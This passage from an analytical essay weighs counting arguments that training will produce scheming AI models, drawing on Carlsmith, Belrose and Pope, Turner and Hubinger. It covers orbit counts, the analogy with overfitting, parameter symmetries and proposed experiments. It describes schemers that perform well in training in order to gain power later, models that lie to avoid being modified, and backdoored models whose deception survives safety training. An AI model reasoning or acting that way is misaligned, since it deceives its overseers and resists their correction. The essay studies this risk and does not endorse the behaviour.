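|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode | It wants the coins |
| Misgeneralised model | Something that closely tracks gold coins in this episode | Getting what it wants also gets the coins |
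| Reward-seeker | Reward in this episode | Coins bring reward |
| Schemer | Almost anything beyond the episode, such as paperclips over all time | Good performance now helps it gain power later |

The first three need fairly specific goals, but a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and each of these would give it the same reason to perform well. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers score well. According to the argument, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

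Carlsmith's counting argument grants that training removes the models that score badly, and counts only those that remain. It therefore avoids the mistake in the cruder argument that training will probably produce a bad goal because most possible goals are bad. The same reasoning would imply that nobody will ever build a car, because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars.

Carlsmith still doesn't accept the inference as it stands, which he calls the strict counting argument. The conclusion would follow if training were equally likely to pick any of the remaining models, but training may favour one kind of model as a whole. Similarly, if Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Carlsmith also imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals,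 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. In a footnote, he adds that the space of goals seems to be infinite and needs "an actual measure" instead of a count.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. In this argument, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal, and says he would like a better way to break it into parts.

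### An orbit version and its missing pieces

To try the orbit technique here, let a goal assign a number to each of ten things: gold coins in this episode, reward in this episode, and the quantities over all time of eight items, such as paperclips and staples. The permutations rearrange the numbers among these ten things.

A goal that gives 1 to coins in this episode and 0 to everything else has an orbit of ten goals. Two of them give the 1 to an outcome in this episode, and eight give it to a long-run outcome. If all eight would make a model scheme, and all ten would earn the same training reward, then scheming goals outnumber non-scheming ones 4 to 1. Swapping the 1 on coins with the 0 on long-run paperclips turns a training saint's goal into a schemer's, and we can match each of the two non-scheming goals with its own four scheming goals, as the theorem on ratios requires.

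The argument depends on both of those conditions. A model that wants paperclips over all time has a reason to collect coins only if it knows that it is in training, expects good performance to leave its goal intact, and expects a chance to pursue that goal later. Carlsmith states assumptions like these explicitly. If one of them fails, a model with the swapped goal no longer earns high reward, so the set of high-reward goals isn't closed under the swap and the proof fails.

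We can't take the missing step from Krakovna and Kramar, even though their swaps stay within the training-compatible goal set. Their proof works only if the agent can't reach, during training, any state whose reward the swap changes. A schemer performs well in training because it expects this to lead to later states that it values, and their proof has to exclude that link between training and later states.

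An orbit claim must also hold in every orbit, and the definition of a schemer doesn't classify every goal. Suppose nine of the ten things get a 1 and the remaining one gets a 0. Every member of this orbit values at least one thing in the episode and at least seven things in the long run. Such a model might collect coins because it wants them or because they help it gain power later. Both motives lead to the same behaviour, so we need a further rule to classify these goals before we can count them. Turner and colleagues didn't face this difficulty because they sorted goals by which action was optimal, whereas scheming depends on why a model acts as it does.

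The 4-to-1 ratio also depends on listing eight long-run items. If we list "the long run" as one item, the orbit has three members and non-schemers outnumber schemers 2 to 1. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares this kind of problem to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about picking a chord of a circle at random. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how to pick the chord. For states in a video game, Turner could answer that the agent's observations come in a definite encoding, but we have no similar basis for dividing up all the long-run goals a model might have.

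Finally, swapping two numbers in a goal while leaving the rest of the model alone assumes that the goal is a separate part. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that training would produce a "goal slot" whose contents we could replace without affecting the model's abilities. Machinery that could serve any goal must keep information the current goal doesn't need, and they argue that networks usually do better by specialising. If they are right, changing the goal also changes the abilities, and the training reward may not stay the same.

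Turner once suggested an argument of this kind in a single line. His 2021 post proving the simplicity-prior bound lists things that symmetry might explain, including the prevalence of deceptive alignment, an older name for roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming. Turner wrote that, given a misaligned model, there are many more ultimate reasons to lie and survive than to tell the truth and be modified.

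This is easier to turn into an orbit claim, since lying and telling the truth are actions. Suppose telling the truth leads to one final state, in which the developers modify the model, and lying leads to three. If each final state has a different reward, lying is optimal for a patient agent in three quarters of the ways to arrange those rewards. But this counts modification as a single outcome. A modified model could do many different things, and if those differences matter to the original model's goal, telling the truth may lead to as many final states as lying does. Turner's line also leaves out the training reward. When he disowned the post's speculation, he gave this item as his example and wrote that deceptive alignment "is not known to be 'prevalent.'"

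### The same count predicts overfitting

The most damaging objection applies regardless of these details. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Belrose and Pope point out that we can argue for overfitting in exactly the way that Carlsmith argues for scheming. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalise, but it can overfit by doing almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

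People used to find this argument persuasive. A popular 2006 textbook illustrates it by noting that infinitely many polynomials pass exactly through a given set of points, and almost all of them are terrible at predicting the next point.

Belrose and Pope apply the argument to an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of numbers, and their sums can take 19,999 values. The number of possible functions from pairs to sums is therefore

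19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

The network was trained on only 992 of the pairs. That leaves about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions that get every training example right. Belrose and Pope couldn't compute the share of these that also get more than half of the new examples right, because it was too small for their software. A rough estimate is 1 in 10^185,000,000. Networks trained on this problem still generalise to new sums.

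Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to represent them can't be why they don't matter. They trained networks with a reward for doing poorly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training data and close to chance on new data, and many had weights close to those of good networks. On a task where guessing scores 50%, the bad networks scored below 53% on new examples, while ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%. Wider networks can represent more functions, most of them bad, so by the counting argument they should generalise worse, but they usually generalise better.

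In his 2024 essay, inspired by a draft by Belrose and Pope, Turner adds that the two arguments share a mechanism as well as a form, because what a model will want in new situations is a question about how it generalises.

### An orbit claim that is true and predicts badly

Neither Belrose and Pope nor Turner states the objection in terms of orbits, but a small example can show how to do so. Suppose the network never saw six particular sums in training, and their correct answers are all different. If a function gets every training example right, permuting its answers to these six sums leaves its training answers unchanged, so every function in its orbit fits the training data equally well. The orbit version of the scheming argument needed this property but couldn't guarantee it.

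The function that gets all six sums right has an orbit of 720 members:

| New sums answered correctly | Members of the orbit |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 2 | 135 |
| 1 | 264 |
| 0 | 265 |

At most half of the answers are right in 704 of the members, and more than half are right in only 16.

Other orbits contain functions that repeat an answer or give answers that are wrong for all six sums. An averaging argument covers every case:

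1. The correct answers are all different, so each of a function's six answers is correct for at most one of the sums.
2. Across the orbit, each answer lands on any particular sum in one sixth of the arrangements. It is therefore in the right place at most one sixth of the time.
3. There are six answers, so the average number of correct ones is at most 6 × 1/6 = 1.
4. If more than a quarter of the members had four or more correct answers, the average would be higher than 1.

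So in every orbit, at least three quarters of the members get at most half of the new sums right. (Checking each case shows that the lowest share in any orbit is 704 out of 720.) This is about as good an orbit claim as one could ask for, because it holds without exception, the ratio is at least 3 to 1, and the permutations don't change training performance.

A network that has learned to add is still one of the 16 exceptions. Training doesn't give the rearrangements equal probability, because the answers to the training sums carry information about the answers to the new ones. With 100 new sums, the same proof gives a larger majority, at least 50 in 51, but the forecast is just as wrong. So even with a valid orbit count for scheming, we would need a separate reason to think that training treats the permuted goals alike.

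### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has made counting arguments himself, agreed in the online discussion that counting functions doesn't work, but denied that he had done so. He said the right things to count are programs or network parameter settings, and many different programs can compute the same function.

He gave the example of data points on a straight line. There seems to be only one way to learn the line and a great many ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But many programs draw the same line, since we can take the shortest one and add instructions that have no effect.

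Another commenter made the point with a one-megabyte file, or 8 million bits. If a table of memorised examples takes up half the file, the other 4 million bits can be anything, which gives 2^4,000,000 files. If a general rule takes 1,000 bytes, it leaves 7,992,000 bits free for comments and other padding, which gives 2^7,992,000 files. Under this count, files that generalise vastly outnumber files that memorise. So it makes the right prediction about overfitting, and Belrose and Pope's comparison doesn't refute it.

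Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A specification that ends after "the goal is" is shorter than one that ends with "the goal is helpfulness". The random bits that follow the shorter one then determine the goal, and nearly all of the resulting goals would be ones that nobody intended.

A rough calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose a network's parameters amount to N bits, and every capable model has to fix c of them. A model that wants what its developers intend must fix another h bits to specify that goal. A schemer must fix another s bits for the reasoning that leads it to perform well in training, but the bits that specify its goal are free. Then

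number of schemers / number of intended models = 2^(N−c−s) / 2^(N−c−h) = 2^(h−s)

If h is 300 and s is 200, schemers win by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If the values are swapped, they lose by the same factor. The number of goals a schemer could have doesn't affect the result, because bits that specify an arbitrary goal count the same as bits that do nothing.

The dispute is then about the sizes of h and s. One critic of Carlsmith's report argued that s is large. He said the counting argument would also imply that an image generator first draws a llama internally and then deletes it, because there are many possible llamas and only one way to leave them out. But the machinery for drawing and deleting a llama restricts the parameters far more than the choice of llama frees them. Having a hidden goal and reasoning from it to good performance requires extra machinery of the same kind. Hubinger replied that every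 model has to work out somehow what good performance requires. A model whose goal is to do well in training needs a built-in specification of what that means, while a schemer can derive it from knowledge of the world that it needs anyway. The two disagree about whether h or s is larger, and neither had an estimate of them.

Hubinger himself said that we don't understand the parameter space of real networks well enough to count in it effectively. Turner took this as a reason to doubt that the earlier arguments had ever been about parameters. A co-author of the overfitting essay went further and said that the correct calculation would use the probability distribution from which developers draw a network's starting weights, and so wouldn't be a counting argument. That distribution has a known origin, so using it doesn't require an appeal to indifference.

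### Permuting hidden units

Parameters do have exact permutation symmetries, which makes them look like a natural place for an orbit argument. A network's hidden units are the small calculations between its input and its output. Take a network with two of them:

- unit 1 computes max(0, 2x), and the output multiplies it by 3;
- unit 2 computes max(0, x − 4), and the output multiplies it by 1.

For x = 5, the units give 10 and 1, and the output is 3 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 31. If we swap the units along with their output weights, we get 1 × 1 + 3 × 10, which is still 31. The output also stays the same for every other x. A layer with 512 units has more than 10^1,166 such rearrangements.

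The networks in each of these orbits all compute the same function, so either all of them scheme or none do. This makes the orbits useless for comparing schemers with other models. A single capable network that doesn't scheme refutes the claim that schemers are at least as numerous as non-schemers in every orbit, and a single schemer refutes the opposite claim.

We could instead shuffle individual weights without keeping each unit's weights together. This changes the function, but shuffling the weights of a network that can add will almost always produce one that can't. Such a network no longer earns the training reward, so it is neither a schemer nor an honest performer. Permuting hidden units always preserves the reward because it leaves the function unchanged, and nobody has found a set of weight permutations that changes a network's goal and preserves everything else.

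The starting distribution doesn't solve this problem. Developers usually draw the initial weights in a layer independently from the same distribution, so permuting them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is no longer true of individual weights if we keep only the draws that perform well in training. Permuting hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, still leaves the distribution unchanged, but the network computes the same function afterward, so we learn nothing about goals from it.

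### What a defender could still claim

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith granted that his style of reasoning would once have given substantial weight to overfitting, but he didn't think this would have been unreasonable before anyone had looked. He returned to the example of Bob, whose town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, along with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Carlsmith thought that learning Bob went golfing last week shouldn't stop us from expecting him to eat Chinese food. He said that to draw a conclusion about scheming, we need to know which property made training favour networks that generalise, and whether schemers have it too.

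The comparison understates the connection. A taste for golf has little to do with a taste in food, but the same training algorithm produces both a network's answers to new sums and its behaviour in new situations. Carlsmith is still right that showing the weights are unequal doesn't tell us whether they favour scheming or count against it. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and the overfitting example can't support a figure that low by itself. They also offer some evidence about the weights, though only briefly. For instance, networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

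Scheming also differs from overfitting in a way that helps the defender, because a schemer would pass the tests on new examples that researchers use to detect overfitting. It has a reason to give the right answer whenever it thinks somebody is checking. One commenter noted that when researchers placed the coin randomly in only a couple of percent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin, although astronomically many stranger goals also fitted the data. Byrnes answered that scheming was far beyond such simple agents. He argued that for a model that can scheme, every goal is compatible with every problem it solves in training, so varied examples wouldn't narrow down its goals as they did in CoinRun.

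Hubinger pointed to more direct evidence from experiments he worked on, in which researchers trained models to behave badly when they saw a trigger and then gave them safety training. The deceptive reasoning disappeared from small models but survived in large ones. Turner objected that the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves, so the experiments were little evidence of whether training would produce it as a means to some other goal. As evidence about the weights, the experiments show that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove deception once it exists.

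An orbit claim is easiest to defend when it concerns features of goals that training leaves unconstrained. In the example with ten things, the reward depends on coins in this episode and not directly on paperclips or staples over all time, so it might be reasonable to treat the eight long-run items as interchangeable. If developers would accept only one of the eight, and the model cares about exactly one, it has the wrong long-run goal in seven cases out of eight.

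That doesn't show whether the model has a long-run goal at all. Comparing the number of schemers with the number of non-schemers requires a permutation that swaps coins in this episode with something in the long run, and training does treat those two differently. The long-run items may not be interchangeable either, given how strongly salient features influenced the agents that Brown and Young trained.

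Researchers could test the two parts separately. They could train many small models on a task where red and blue tokens pile up across episodes without affecting the reward, and then offer each model a choice between the colours. Repeating the runs with the colours exchanged would show whether training leaves that preference open. To find out whether the models acquire long-run goals at all, researchers would have to check whether any give up reward in the current episode to have more tokens later. They would have to measure how often this happens, since permuting the colours would not reveal it.
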